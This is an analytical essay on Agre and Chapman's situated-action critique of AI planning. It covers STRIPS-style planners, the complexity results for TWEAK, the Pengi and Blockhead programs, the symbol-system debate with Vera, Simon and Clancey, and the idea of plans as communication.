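# Plans as communication: Agre and Chapman's situated-action view of planning

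## The plan as a program, and four arguments against it

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a course of action before taking it. A planning program starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions the agent can perform, then searches for a sequence of those actions that achieves the goal. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers who thought about how a machine might act assumed that acting means making such a plan and then executing it. Philip Agre and David Chapman, two young researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thought this assumption was based on a mistaken idea of what plans are. In *What are plans for?* (1988), they accepted that people make and need plans, but denied that a plan works like a computer program. They thought it works more like directions to the subway, which leave a visitor to work out much of what to do.

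*What Are Plans For?* (1989) began as two position papers for a planning workshop that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored in Santa Cruz in October 1987. MIT issued it as a memo in September 1988, Agre and Chapman reissued it in revised form in October 1989, and the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* published it in June 1990. Chapman had worked in the field he was attacking. For his master's thesis he had built a general-purpose planner and proved that it worked, and the first of the paper's four arguments comes from theorems in that thesis.

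### Planner and executive

Much of the vocabulary comes from STRIPS, a system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. In STRIPS an action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can perform it. It also has an add list, the facts it makes true, and a delete list, the facts it makes false. If S is the set of facts that hold now, then performing the action gives a new set:

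S′ = (S − delete list) ∪ add list

Anything the lists leave out stays as it was.

The standard example is a table with labelled blocks and a robot arm that moves one block at a time. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) works through a version in which PUT-ON(A,B) requires A and B to have clear tops. Afterwards A is on B, B's top is no longer clear, and whatever A was on before is clear. A separate action puts a block on the table.

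Now suppose C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. PUT-ON(A,B) is impossible at first, because C is in the way. If you move C to the table and put A on B, you are stuck again, because B can't go onto C with A on top of it. The plan that works is to move C to the table, then PUT-ON(B,C), then PUT-ON(A,B). Finding it requires checking which actions undo the preconditions of others. Planning researchers worked on this puzzle, called the "Sussman anomaly", for several years in the 1970s.

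In the plan-as-program view, the planner gives its plan to an executive, the part of the system that carries it out. As Agre and Chapman describe it, the executive works through the plan mechanically, checking only the conditions the planner told it to check. It makes no substitutions or changes to the order, and when it gets into trouble it stops and returns control to the planner. In their words, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." The view requires only the execution to be general and mindless; the plan itself could come from a general algorithm, a method that works in one domain, or a search through old cases.

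Agre and Chapman suspect that the word "execution" made this picture seem so natural. To execute an order is to carry it out to the letter, with no room for interpretation. They trace the word's use in AI to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. Agre returned to the book in the panel *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990). He said the book's central thesis was that an organism's behavior has a certain structure because the organism is executing a Plan with that same structure.

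Agre also found two accounts of planning mixed together in it. In one, the agent takes a whole plan from a library, or builds one, and then runs it. This explains why behavior is orderly, but it makes the agent rigid. In the other, the agent assembles its plan a bit at a time, which explains how it adapts but leaves the order unexplained. Agre allowed that the two accounts might fit together in some complicated way, but they can't both be complete.

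A misleading word can explain why few people questioned the plan-as-program view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. The case against the view has to rest on the four arguments.

### Finding the plan may take too long

If a plan is a program, then planning is automatic programming, which runs into problems that no algorithm can solve. Agre and Chapman support this with three theorems that Chapman proved about his own planner, TWEAK, and published in a 1987 journal article.

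The first undecidability theorem is that any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), together with its input, can be written as a planning problem in TWEAK's notation. No algorithm can tell in general whether a Turing machine will halt, so none can tell in general whether a planning problem has a solution, and there is no upper bound on the time a planner may need. Chapman warned that this result is weaker than it looks. His proof needs an infinite initial state to represent the machine's endless tape. It also shows that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, not that the search for it is hard, and the problems in the proof require no backtracking.

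The second undecidability theorem states that planning is undecidable even with a finite initial state if the notation allows actions whose effects depend on the situation in which the agent performs them.

The intractability theorem concerns a smaller problem, which is checking whether a fact will hold at a given point in a plan whatever order the steps end up in. TWEAK has to keep making this check because it leaves the order of its steps open for as long as it can. The check is fast for the simplest kind of action. Once the notation can express conditional actions, effects that depend on the situation, or side effects that follow by deduction, the check is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

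An example that Chapman credits to David McAllester shows where the trouble comes from. Block D has room for two blocks on top, and a plan has three steps, in no fixed order, that put A, B and C on D. If only B or only C is already on D, there is still room for A, but if both are, there isn't. So checking the steps one by one isn't enough. The obvious alternative is to check sets of steps, but twenty steps have more than a million subsets.

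Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) later narrowed these results in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*. They showed that planning is decidable whenever the notation has no function symbols and only finitely many names for things, which covers every blocks world with a finite number of blocks. They also found that people had misread the second theorem as being about actions with conditional effects, when it is about function symbols. Conditional effects make Chapman's checking problem harder, but they don't make it harder to determine whether a plan exists.

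This matters for the 1988 memo, where Agre and Chapman wrote that the bad results get worse quickly as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. That turned out to be false for one important kind of realism. But decidable problems can still be very hard to solve. Even with no variables in the notation, Erol and colleagues list the general problem as PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and probably harder.

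The conclusion doesn't follow from these theorems alone, for two reasons. First, they concern planners that work in any domain, and the plan-as-program view doesn't require such a planner. Chapman had looked at several specific domains and found it easy to devise an efficient check for each, though the check was different each time. The second and bigger reason is that a worst-case theorem shows that some problems in a class are hard, but not how often they come up. Chapman recognized this in 1985, when he wrote that one way out was to hope that the cases that come up in practice are easy. His intuition was that they aren't, but he called the question empirical.

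Chapman gave the same kind of reply when his own work was criticized. The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg had argued that an agent can't avoid planning by storing the right action for every situation, because the store would grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Ginsberg extended the criticism to Pengi, a game-playing program that Agre and Chapman had built to act without plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered that this kind of counting applies to arbitrary functions, and would equally prove that vision and business data processing are impossible. Real tasks, he argued, have structure that a well-designed system exploits. That seems right, but a defender of planning should say the same about Chapman's theorems, and he acknowledged in the same article that he had used similar complexity arguments against planning.

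Planners now solve far more typical problems than they did in 1998. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from competitions held between 1998 and 2023 on problems from 42 domains, with half an hour per problem. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 problems, Fast Forward, from 2000, solved 537, and the best from 2023 solved 953. All the planners ran on the same modern hardware, so faster chips can't explain the difference.

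Fast Forward also used an approach that Chapman had expected to fail. It searches through fully specified states of the world, so it never needs the NP-hard check on partially ordered plans. Chapman thought that avoiding the check would lead to exponential backtracking instead, though he noted that nobody had proved it. Good heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, have limited that backtracking on many problems.

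Another test used 360 newly generated tasks, some with up to 477 blocks and some with plans of over a thousand steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, solved 245 with no outside tools. It used vastly more computation than conventional planners, which typically need only seconds on a single processor core.

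Each of them failed on about a third of the tasks, so intractability is still a problem, though planners can now solve much harder problems than they could in 1988. The argument from intractability is the weakest of the four reasons to give up the plan-as-program view. But the benchmarks give the planner a complete and correct description of a world in which only the agent's actions change anything, so success on them is no evidence against the other three arguments.

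### The world changes while the agent acts

The early planners worked in simulated worlds of that kind, where a sequence of actions could provably reach the goal. In a real building, other people move things. Agre and Chapman divide the reasons for dropping or changing a plan into contingencies and opportunities. Suppose you want a pen and plan to get one from the kitchen. If you find the kitchen shut, that is a contingency. If you notice another pen lying on a desk before you get there, that is an opportunity, and a mechanical executive will miss it.

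Checking preconditions doesn't catch every problem, either. Perhaps you can put your pants on over your shoes without violating any precondition, but it usually isn't sensible. Agre and Chapman think a new plan is needed whenever following the old one stops being sensible. Judging this can require all of the planner's knowledge, which the executive lacks by design.

The simplest answer from planning researchers was to put conditional branches in the plan, which works for the surprises the planner anticipates. A more ambitious answer was interleaved planning, in which the executive returns control to the planner when something fails, and the planner makes a new plan from the new situation. Agre and Chapman replied that such a system reasons only after something has failed. They also criticized "reactive planning", a label several groups used for systems that choose actions as they go. They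 called the phrase a contradiction in terms because many of these systems made no plans. Most of the systems looked to them like the executive half of an interleaved planner with a library of ready-made plans attached.

At least one prominent planner, Drew McDermott of Yale, conceded the point about opportunities. He did so in his summary of the session on planning and execution, one of the summaries William Swartout collected in *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning* (1988) from the sessions at which the paper's two forerunners appeared. McDermott imagines a military robot on its way to mine a road so that the enemy can't use it. The robot finds that a bridge on the road is already gone. It should recognize that the job is done, but a system that repairs only the broken piece of its plan will look for another way across the river. The more of the plan the robot reconsiders, the fewer such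 opportunities it misses, but the longer it takes.

On contingencies, however, the planners had a better case than the memo suggests. James Firby, on the 1990 panel with Agre, described a system whose plans are lists of tasks. Each task has a test for whether it is satisfied and several methods for achieving it. When the system reaches a task, it picks a method based on its current information about the world, and it tries again until the test succeeds. It therefore doesn't need a separate replanning step after a failure.

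This only partly fits the view of a plan as a program, because the methods are more or less programs but the executive no longer just carries out instructions mechanically. McDermott still treated plans as programs in a 1991 lecture. He said that every robot runs some program, and that its plan is the part of that program whose future execution it reasons about explicitly. Bare sequences of actions were too simple to serve as a real robot's program, but a program can also contain loops, conditionals and instructions to look around. Agre and Chapman's argument is effective against a fixed list of steps run by an interpreter that ignores its surroundings, but much weaker against a program that keeps sensing as it runs. Such a program must still specify in advance everything worth noticing, and the list of things that might count as an opportunity has no obvious end.

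### Plans would need too much detail

Nobody in the dispute thought that a planner could spell out every movement of a realistic task. The executive must therefore fill in some of the details, and the planner needs some idea of which ones it can leave out. A smart executive needs a shorter plan than a dumb one because the plan can omit whatever the executive can work out for itself. Unlike the planner, the executive can also decide what to do by looking at how the world actually turned out.

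Programmers deal with detail by writing subroutines, and planners can do the same. The planner keeps a library of subplans, each with a contract that specifies what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The planner then reasons only about the contracts, so "fetch a pen" becomes a single step, and whoever wrote that subplan has to handle details such as opening doors and drawers.

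Agre and Chapman object that the executive still can't depart from the plan except by giving up, and that a subplan is very hard to write because it has to fulfill its contract whatever the circumstances. In the kitchen example, "fetch a pen" would have to succeed with the door locked, the light out and someone asleep in the next room. In a complicated domain, any of these details might also affect the order in which the agent should pursue its larger goals, and then the levels can't be kept neatly separate.

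The claim about contracts is plausible, but Agre and Chapman say only that a truly hierarchical breakdown "may not be possible" in complex domains, and they give no domain where it demonstrably fails. People at the workshop were more hopeful. Theodore Linden, who chaired the session on plan representation, pointed to abstraction as a way to avoid the exponential growth in most planning algorithms. He also suggested that execution at one level might involve planning at the level below, so the executive could be as smart as anyone liked. By Linden's account, Agre rejected this route to a smart plan user because it is difficult, and the alternatives were not yet clear. The difficulty is a fair engineering concern, but it falls well short of a refutation. The argument holds up best in its observation that how long a plan has to be depends on who will use it.

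### Which block is A?

To carry out PUT-ON(A,B), an agent has to find A and B. In a simulated blocks world this takes no work, because the symbol A in the plan and the block A in the simulation are entries in the same computer. A robot has to match the symbols to colored patches in a camera image. Agre and Chapman say the matching would be easy enough if every object carried a bar code, and an engineer can sometimes arrange for that. But suitcases at an airport, cars in a parking lot and turns off a highway take work to tell apart, and almost any piece of knowledge might help. For example, you might know that your suitcase is the one with the broken wheel, or that you parked near the exit because you were late.

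The planners at Santa Cruz conceded much of this point too. McDermott wrote in his summary that sending a robot a command like (PUTON A B) does no good. The robot has to find A and B, keep hold of A, follow a path that avoids collisions, and check that A arrived, and sensing has to be part of the behavior from the start. He even wondered whether commands should name objects like A and B. Perhaps nobody cares about A in particular and we just want shiny metal things on tables, in which case we could build a machine that heads for shiny things and then for tables.

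The obvious defense is that a perception module can match symbols to objects and leave the planning to the planner. Thomas Dean, who chaired another of the workshop's sessions, criticized a similar approach, in which the planner calls on primitive routines that somehow cope with a changing situation. He wrote that it ignores the problem "by relegating it to someone else's module."

Agre and Chapman think the division of labor hides a bigger problem than object recognition. At every moment, the user of a plan has to work out how it relates to the current situation, including which part applies now, whether this is the right turn, and whether the last step is finished. They believe this is much of the work of using a plan, and that it requires knowledge of the domain and an ability to improvise, neither of which a programming-language interpreter has. Better cameras would help a robot find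 block A, but not judge whether the instruction still made sense. However, the evidence for this comes mostly from watching people, and Agre and Chapman acknowledge that they don't know whether the same must be true of robots.

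## How an agent can act without a plan: improvisation and the Pengi program

Agre and Chapman thought that people improvise most of their everyday activity, deciding anew at each moment what to do based on the current situation. Someone who is improvising can think about the future and consult a plan, but the decision is always about what to do now.

Agre (1988) developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*. He thought that the world is mostly benign, that life is mostly routine, and that routines can have an order nobody represents. For example, if you always take the top bowl from the stack and put it back on top once it is clean, you will eat from the same bowl every day without ever deciding to. He contrasted this with the view he had learned in AI classes, that only plans make behavior orderly and that life is a series of problems in a fundamentally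 hostile world.

Agre argued that an agent can decide what to do afresh at every moment without much computation, because its reasons for acting are nearly always the same as they were a moment earlier and it only has to update what has changed. He wrote a program that worked this way. At every step it weighed conflicting options, and whenever it reached a new conclusion, it recorded the reasons so that it could reach the same conclusion with less computation the next time.

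Improvisation also differs from reflex. James Firby, who built the system of task lists with tests for success, wrote in 1987 that Agre and Chapman thought complex activity arises without any anticipation of the future. They replied in the memo that he had misread them, and blamed the misreading on the extreme brevity of their published papers. In their account, an improviser looks ahead but doesn't have to carry out a fixed sequence of steps.

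### Pengi

To show that a machine could work like this, Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays the arcade game Pengo. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) said that its activity looks planned although it needs no explicit model of the world. The player steers a penguin around a maze of ice cubes while bees chase it, and a bee that gets close enough kills the penguin. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube into it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line, horizontally or vertically. The bees can kick cubes too, so the maze keeps changing.

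Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system that moves the penguin, and a central system that connects them. The central system consists entirely of combinational logic, so its output depends only on its present input. It has no memory, so it can't store a plan or keep its place in one. Any memory Pengi has is in the visual system.

The design of Pengi's visual system comes from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, who proposed that people answer questions about a scene by running visual routines. These are sequences of simple operations, such as finding an object of a certain kind, marking it and moving the mark along. Pengi uses similar routines to check whatever matters at the moment, such as whether anything lies between an ice cube and a bee.

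Pengi keeps track of objects using what Agre and Chapman called deictic representation. A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, that stays with that bee throughout the game. Pengi instead uses the-bee-I-am-chasing, which picks out a bee by its relation to the player and its part in what the player is doing, so it can refer to different bees at different times. A single connection in the circuit can then link "the-bee-I-am-chasing is running away" to a suitable action, whichever bee it is.

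Agre argued in his thesis that keeping track of which object is which is usually a hindrance, because it is so hard to know. He allowed that an agent might also use other kinds of representation, such as language, which has its own ways of identifying things. Such a representation would be useful at the airport, where you need to find your own suitcase rather than one like it.

### The fourth kick

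The memo works through a position in which no ice cube is in line with the bee. The penguin is near a cube that Agre and Chapman call the projectile cube, and further to the right is another, the stop cube. If the penguin kicks the projectile cube to the right, it will slide until it hits the stop cube, and it will then be directly above the bee. A planner would come up with four steps:

1. Go to the left side of the projectile cube.
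2. Kick it.
3. Go to the top of the projectile cube.
4. Kick it.

While running these steps, an executive has to keep checking a long list of conditions to make sure the plan still applies, because the bee might wander off, another bee might attack, or a bee might kick a cube out of place.

Pengi may well make the same four moves without a plan. If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is between them, Pengi kicks the cube. If such a cube is nearby but out of reach, Pengi moves the penguin toward it, since the bee may still be in line when the penguin arrives. If no cube is in line but there is a projectile cube with a stop cube in the right place, Pengi sends the penguin to kick the projectile cube at the stop cube.

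In Agre and Chapman's comparison, the executive makes the final kick because its program counter, the number that marks its place in the plan, has reached four, whereas Pengi kicks because the cube is next to the penguin and in line with a bee. Pengi would do the same if a bee had happened to knock the cube there. If the target has moved away by then, Pengi has no plan to cancel or repair, so it does whatever suits the new position.

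It is less clear how much foresight this involves. Agre and Chapman say that Pengi visualizes what will happen by looking for arrangements of cubes and bees that predict a course of events. But the designers supplied the knowledge that a stop cube is useful. They imagined common patterns of play and then built the circuit to produce them, so Pengi recognizes a promising position without working out why it is promising.

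Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi played "a pretty decent game" with its circuit only partly finished. It dropped one pattern of play when something went wrong, took up another when a chance arose, and combined patterns in useful ways that they hadn't anticipated. It also regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for. They gave no scores in the memo, so it is hard to say how well it played.

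### Would the table be too big?

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) aimed his argument about the exponential growth of stored actions mainly at the universal plan, proposed by the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers. A universal plan is in effect a table that lists the right action for every possible situation, so the agent only has to look up its current situation. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to do some thinking between looking and acting. He counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that gets some situations wrong.

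The argument works by counting. Suppose an agent has n yes-or-no sensors and two possible actions. It can face 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different tables that assign an action to each one. But only 2ᵐ descriptions are m bits long, so most of the tables need about 2ⁿ bits, however cleverly you encode them. With 30 sensors that is about a billion bits, and each additional sensor doubles the number.

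Apart from the structure of real tasks, Chapman pointed to Pengi's memory. Pengi's visual system keeps track of what it has marked, so Pengi can act differently on two occasions when its sensors read the same, which a table from sensor readings to actions could not do. Chapman cited work by John Tsotsos, who had shown that a visual system with no memory and no constraints on what it might see would need exponentially large circuits. With a small amount of memory, the size needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

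Ginsberg had suggested that universal plans couldn't handle the "fruitcake problem", which is to stack lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". In response, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a slightly more general problem, copying whatever stack it is given as a model. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, possible configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in every one, and its central circuit has only 152 logic gates.

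Blockhead does this with five visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. It can move a marker onto another marker, walk it a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, or drop it on a block with a particular letter. It first finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. Then it finds another block with the same letter, moves a marker to the top of the pile on that block, and puts the pile on the table one block at a time. When the block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack, moves its first marker up to the next block of the model, and repeats the process. It stops when that marker is over empty space.

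Most of the 10⁵⁶ configurations differ in ways that don't matter for this procedure. If there is junk on top of the block you need, you don't have to know what it is. The same procedure would solve the Sussman anomaly in the same three moves as a planner.

Blockhead is a good answer to Ginsberg's argument in its general form, because it shows that a task with an astronomical number of situations may need only a tiny circuit. It doesn't show that most tasks are like this. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial system that he had written in a day to solve a trivial problem. He had also worked out in advance a stacking procedure that always succeeds, though it may take a few extra moves.

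Blockhead didn't have to interpret images either. In theory its visual system worked on pixels, but Chapman let it read the blocks directly from the simulation to make the program easier to write. Agre and Chapman had criticized planners for taking a similar shortcut.

### What the designers had to foresee

Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice, and is blind to certain kinds of new situations. He regarded these as limits of one program, not of the research behind it, and hoped that an ability to learn new skills might deal with all three.

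Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades, thought the problem went deeper. Masís (2014) reports Dreyfus's 2007 verdict in *Making AI Philosophical Again*. Agre had drawn on Martin Heidegger's account of how things appear to someone busy using them. To someone hammering, for example, a hammer is less an object with properties than something to hammer with. Dreyfus credited Agre with understanding this better than he had himself, but he thought that Pengi reduced it to rules again. When an ice cube is close, Pengi follows a rule to kick it, with no skill or learning involved. Dreyfus called the approach a dead end and thought Agre had dodged the frame problem, which here means the problem of telling which facts are relevant as a situation changes.

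Masís largely agrees. He argues that human existence is open in a way that a program probably can't capture. Agre never claimed that Pengi captured it. Masís quotes him as writing that Pengi doesn't understand what it is doing, and that no computer ever has to any significant degree. Masís thinks Agre contributed most by demanding that engineers notice the philosophical assumptions in their work.

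Dreyfus's point about relevance is harder to dismiss. Pengi's designers had to specify in advance everything the program should notice, as does anyone who writes a plan that includes sensing during execution. That was manageable because Pengo has only a few kinds of objects, but a kitchen or an office has far more.

### Symbols after all

Agre and Chapman borrowed an idea from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon had suggested that an ant's path looks complicated because the ground is complicated, while the ant itself may be quite simple. Agre and Chapman thought the same might be true of a Pengo player. But Simon didn't accept that Pengi broke with earlier AI. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that Pengi and programs like it are ordinary symbol systems.

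They defined a physical symbol system as one with a memory for patterns, called symbols, and processes that form symbols from sensory input, modify them, and produce movements from them. It must be able to compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. A pattern counts as a symbol if it denotes something, meaning that the system can use the pattern to access that thing in order to affect it or be affected by it. Such a system doesn't have to plan, because a stimulus can give rise to a symbol that leads directly to an action.

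By this definition, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is a symbol, because it denotes any bee that is doing the chasing. Vera and Simon pointed out that phrases like "that bee" and pronouns like "she" also refer to different things at different times, and nobody thinks this makes them nonsymbolic. They also counted the visual markers as internal representations, because the markers aren't physically attached to anything on the screen and so must be inside the program.

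Vera and Simon's best example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. They described two programs that solve it. The first keeps a stack of goals in memory and hardly needs to look at the disks. The second keeps no such stack. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. Otherwise it tries to move the largest disk in the way. If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, only the second program can continue from the new position.

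The rules of the program that looks refer to things like "the largest disk not on the goal peg", which can be different disks at different times, just as the-bee-I-am-chasing can be different bees. Yet the program was a conventional symbolic one, and Simon had published the idea in 1979, well before Pengi.

How people solve the puzzle also fits a little awkwardly with Agre's view that practice turns fresh reasoning into routine. Vera and Simon report that beginners often go by what they see, but tend to plan the movement of whole piles as they improve. But the disks stay where you leave them, which makes planning much safer than it would be in Pengo.

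In his 1997 book *Computation and Human Experience*, which Masís quotes, Agre explained what he thought was distinctive about deictic representation. A name like the-car-I-am-passing, he wrote, designates "a role that an object might play" in an interaction over time, rather than a particular object, and it only makes sense as part of that activity. He wanted to keep the idea of representation but reform it.

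Vera and Simon could have accepted most of this, since they had already said that such a name can apply to any bee in the right position. In the memo, Agre and Chapman had called deictic representation a theory of representation. They denied that Pengi builds models of its environment and reasons about them, but not that it represents things. So Vera and Simon were right that Pengi contains symbols in their sense, but this was not much of an objection to how Pengi works.

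Calling Pengi a symbol system doesn't explain much about how it works, either. The cognitive scientist William Clancey (1993) made this complaint in a reply also called *Situated Action*. He wrote that the definition of a symbol system lumps together vending machines, expert systems, cats and people. If all of these are symbol systems, learning that Pengi is one too doesn't help anyone build a better robot or understand the brain. Agre had made a similar complaint about planning in his thesis, where he wrote that anything people do can count as planning if you look at it in the right way.

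Clancey also thought that Vera and Simon had confused two kinds of symbol. A biologist can read DNA as a code, but the organism carrying it doesn't. Likewise, an engineer can interpret a structure inside a robot as standing for a bee even if the robot interprets nothing. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that Pengi resembles people in this respect. Clancey also proposed that brains coordinate perception and movement without stored symbols, which is a claim about neurons that no game-playing program could settle.

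### Where this leaves plans

The two sides disagreed less about plans than about symbols. Vera and Simon accepted that people often act without planning, and they weren't defending a smart planner with a dumb executive. Their account of how people do plan didn't resemble running a program. A chess master looks many moves ahead, but only to choose the next move, and then thinks again after the opponent replies. They thought most human plans are probably "strategies", in which later actions depend on how the situation turns out.

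Pengi and the puzzle program that looks at the disks both show that a program can behave in an orderly way without a hidden plan. Whether such programs have goals is a separate question. Vera and Simon pointed out that Pengo is an easy case, because everything that matters is on the screen and the player controls only one figure. They contrasted it with Phoenix, which fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers have reflexes that keep them out of the flames, but a separate component plans how to deploy them over several hours. Phoenix's designers doubted that reflexes alone could manage resources or arrange for several vehicles to meet.

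Chapman was too pessimistic in 1989 when he dismissed hybrids that combine a classical planner with a reactive system. He thought that planning took so much computation, and reactive systems looked ahead so little, that even together they were useless. Vera and Simon described Navlab, a robot vehicle that had driven itself along a half-mile suburban course with three intersections. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's behavior kept the vehicle on the road, and a navigator with a map took over when the vehicle had to choose a direction.

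Agre and Chapman suggested that even Pengi might have to consult a plan if the game got harder. They imagined this plan would be in natural language, or something very like it, and would offer advice about tricky situations. But Pengi neither makes nor uses plans, so it couldn't show how an improvising agent would follow such advice. Chapman later built another program, Sonja, to find out.

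## The plan as communication: what using a plan involves

Chapman wrote Sonja to explore an idea from the second half of the memo. If a plan isn't a program, something else has to explain how a few written words can help someone cross a city. Agre and Chapman thought that using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. You have to work out what the words mean where you are, and then decide what to do about them.

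Agre and Chapman contrasted the plan-as-communication view with the plan-as-program view on three points. The first is how an agent uses a plan. Unlike a mechanical executive, a person usually knows roughly what they are doing and why, and consults the plan along with other things, such as a scratch pad, a string tied around a finger, the layout of their tools, or their feelings. For such a person, a plan is good enough if they can somehow use it to do what it describes, and often it is just a reminder.

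Plans-as-programs also represent actions differently from plans-as-communication. An instruction in a programming language produces the same action wherever it occurs, so the program has to specify everything. A speaker can leave most things out, because the meaning of a sentence depends on who is using it and where.

In the plan-as-program view, the planner thoroughly considers only the initial situation. Agre and Chapman thought that all action takes place in a particular, changing situation, and that things outside your control can be useful as well as troublesome.

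### What came from Suchman

Much of this came from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, who had introduced Agre and Chapman to the sociology behind it. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with two navigators taken from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination but no course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his route.

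Suchman claimed that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. The European navigator still has to steer in the wind and current he meets, whatever course he has charted. She saw plans as resources that people use to deliberate about what to do and, afterwards, to explain what they did. She studied a large photocopier with a computerized help system, whose designers had assumed that users' actions reflect underlying plans. She concluded that the machine was severely limited by its insensitivity to users' particular circumstances.

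Suchman's approach came from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of each other in everyday life. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, once asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. He kept asking for more precision until the students gave up and called the task impossible. Suchman thought more time wouldn't have helped, because every explanation they wrote added something new to explain. She therefore doubted that the speakers had been drawing on a fixed list of background assumptions in their heads.

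In the panel that Hammond and colleagues published in 1990, Agre credited Suchman with the view of plans as resources. He and Chapman added to this view a design for a machine that improvises, which let them ask what such a machine would need in order to use a plan. Children learn to cooperate before they make plans for themselves, and Agre and Chapman also hypothesized that the ability to plan grows out of talking with other people during shared activities.

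### Three blocks in Boston

Agre lived about three blocks from a subway station in Boston, along a route that was hard to describe without a map. He and Chapman told three people who didn't know the area to go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill, and take the first right. The station would be on their left. All three found it without difficulty.

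The walk was more complicated than the directions. Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, which bothered the walkers, though they all went the right way. A fence forced them to detour briefly to the right before going up the hill, and they had to cross the street that runs up it. There was a parking lot before the first right, and they had to realize that neither the lot nor a driveway counted as a street.

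They could fill these gaps because they could see where they were. "The hill" was clear enough because only one hill is visible from that corner. They also already knew how to cross a road and recognize a subway station. Agre and Chapman pointed out that following directions well can even mean disobeying them. If the street was full of slush or dangerous-looking people, as it often was, a sensible person wouldn't walk to the end of it.

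Agre and Chapman generalized from this example, suggesting that all plans depend on understandings shared by their makers and users, that these understandings are too many to list, and that nobody could express a plan for the real world without relying on them. This made them doubt that people have a general-purpose faculty for constructing plans.

The three successful walks show only that very sparse directions can be enough for adults who know how cities work. Agre and Chapman didn't report trying vaguer directions, or giving directions to people from somewhere very different, so we don't know how much they could have left out before someone got lost.

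A defender of planning could also say that a library of subplans is meant for tasks like crossing a street. Chapman later answered this on his website, Meaningness, with the example of a recipe that calls for two eggs. He argued that a cook has no stored procedure for adding eggs and has to improvise each time, because the circumstances are never exactly the same. This shows that a completely rigid procedure would fail, but a more flexible one, like Firby's tasks with several methods each, might work.

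Cases where directions fail are a better test of the theory. In *Writing and Representation*, Agre (1988) described looking for a friend's house on Upper Big Tree Road. The directions told him to take the middle road of a three-way fork and stop at the first house on the left, near a white Honda. He could see only two roads, so he decided that a large driveway was the third. The middle road immediately split, with a large sign for Upper Big Tree Road, but he was already looking for a house and didn't notice the split. He went down the wrong branch and came to a house on the left with a white Honda outside. Even when something was clearly wrong, the Honda made him reluctant to give up his interpretation.

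The story supports the claim that relating a text to a place takes work, since Agre had to decide what counted as a fork. But it also suggests that "resource" can be too mild a word for a plan, because the directions changed what Agre saw and he found it hard to put them aside.

### "Turn left!"

Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games in which two players move through a maze and fight monsters together. The players were already good at these games and could see the same screen, so they needed to say very little. Sometimes one player just said "No!", which was enough because the other could plausibly be doing only two things and was doing the wrong one.

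Players often told each other to turn left, and the listener usually didn't do so immediately. Sometimes she hadn't reached the doorway yet, and turning would have taken her into a wall. If a monster was hiding behind a door on the right, she might turn right and kill it first, so that it couldn't shoot her in the back. One player went past the turn to pick up a valuable energy pod and then came back. If there was no left turn but a right turn was obviously correct, the listener might assume that the speaker had mixed up the words in the heat of the moment, and turn right without comment. The speaker didn't think the listener had disobeyed in any of these cases.

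Agre and Chapman explained how such short instructions can work with three ideas:

- *Indexicality* means that people interpret words by reference to their present circumstances. "Left" picks out a particular corridor because of where the listener's figure is and which way it is facing.
- *Projection* means imagining what will happen next, both if you follow the instruction and if you don't. This is how the listener knows that turning left now would expose her to the monster.
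- *Reflexiveness* means that each player's understanding of the situation includes the other player's understanding of it. "No!" works only if the listener thinks she is doing the thing the speaker objects to, and also thinks that the speaker sees her as doing it, and so on.

In the game Gauntlet, where monsters always head straight for the players, one player pointed at the screen and told the others not to go below an imaginary line. The line ran along the edge of a wall, and anyone who crossed it would bring monsters streaming around the corner. Nobody withdrew the instruction, but everyone eventually crossed the line because they all understood that it was time to attack those monsters.

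If going right can count as following an instruction to turn left, what would count as disobeying it? Agre and Chapman answered that people watching the tape generally agree about whether a player has followed an instruction, and that a player says "huh?" when she can't make sense of one. They gave no figures for either claim, or for how often the players misunderstood each other.

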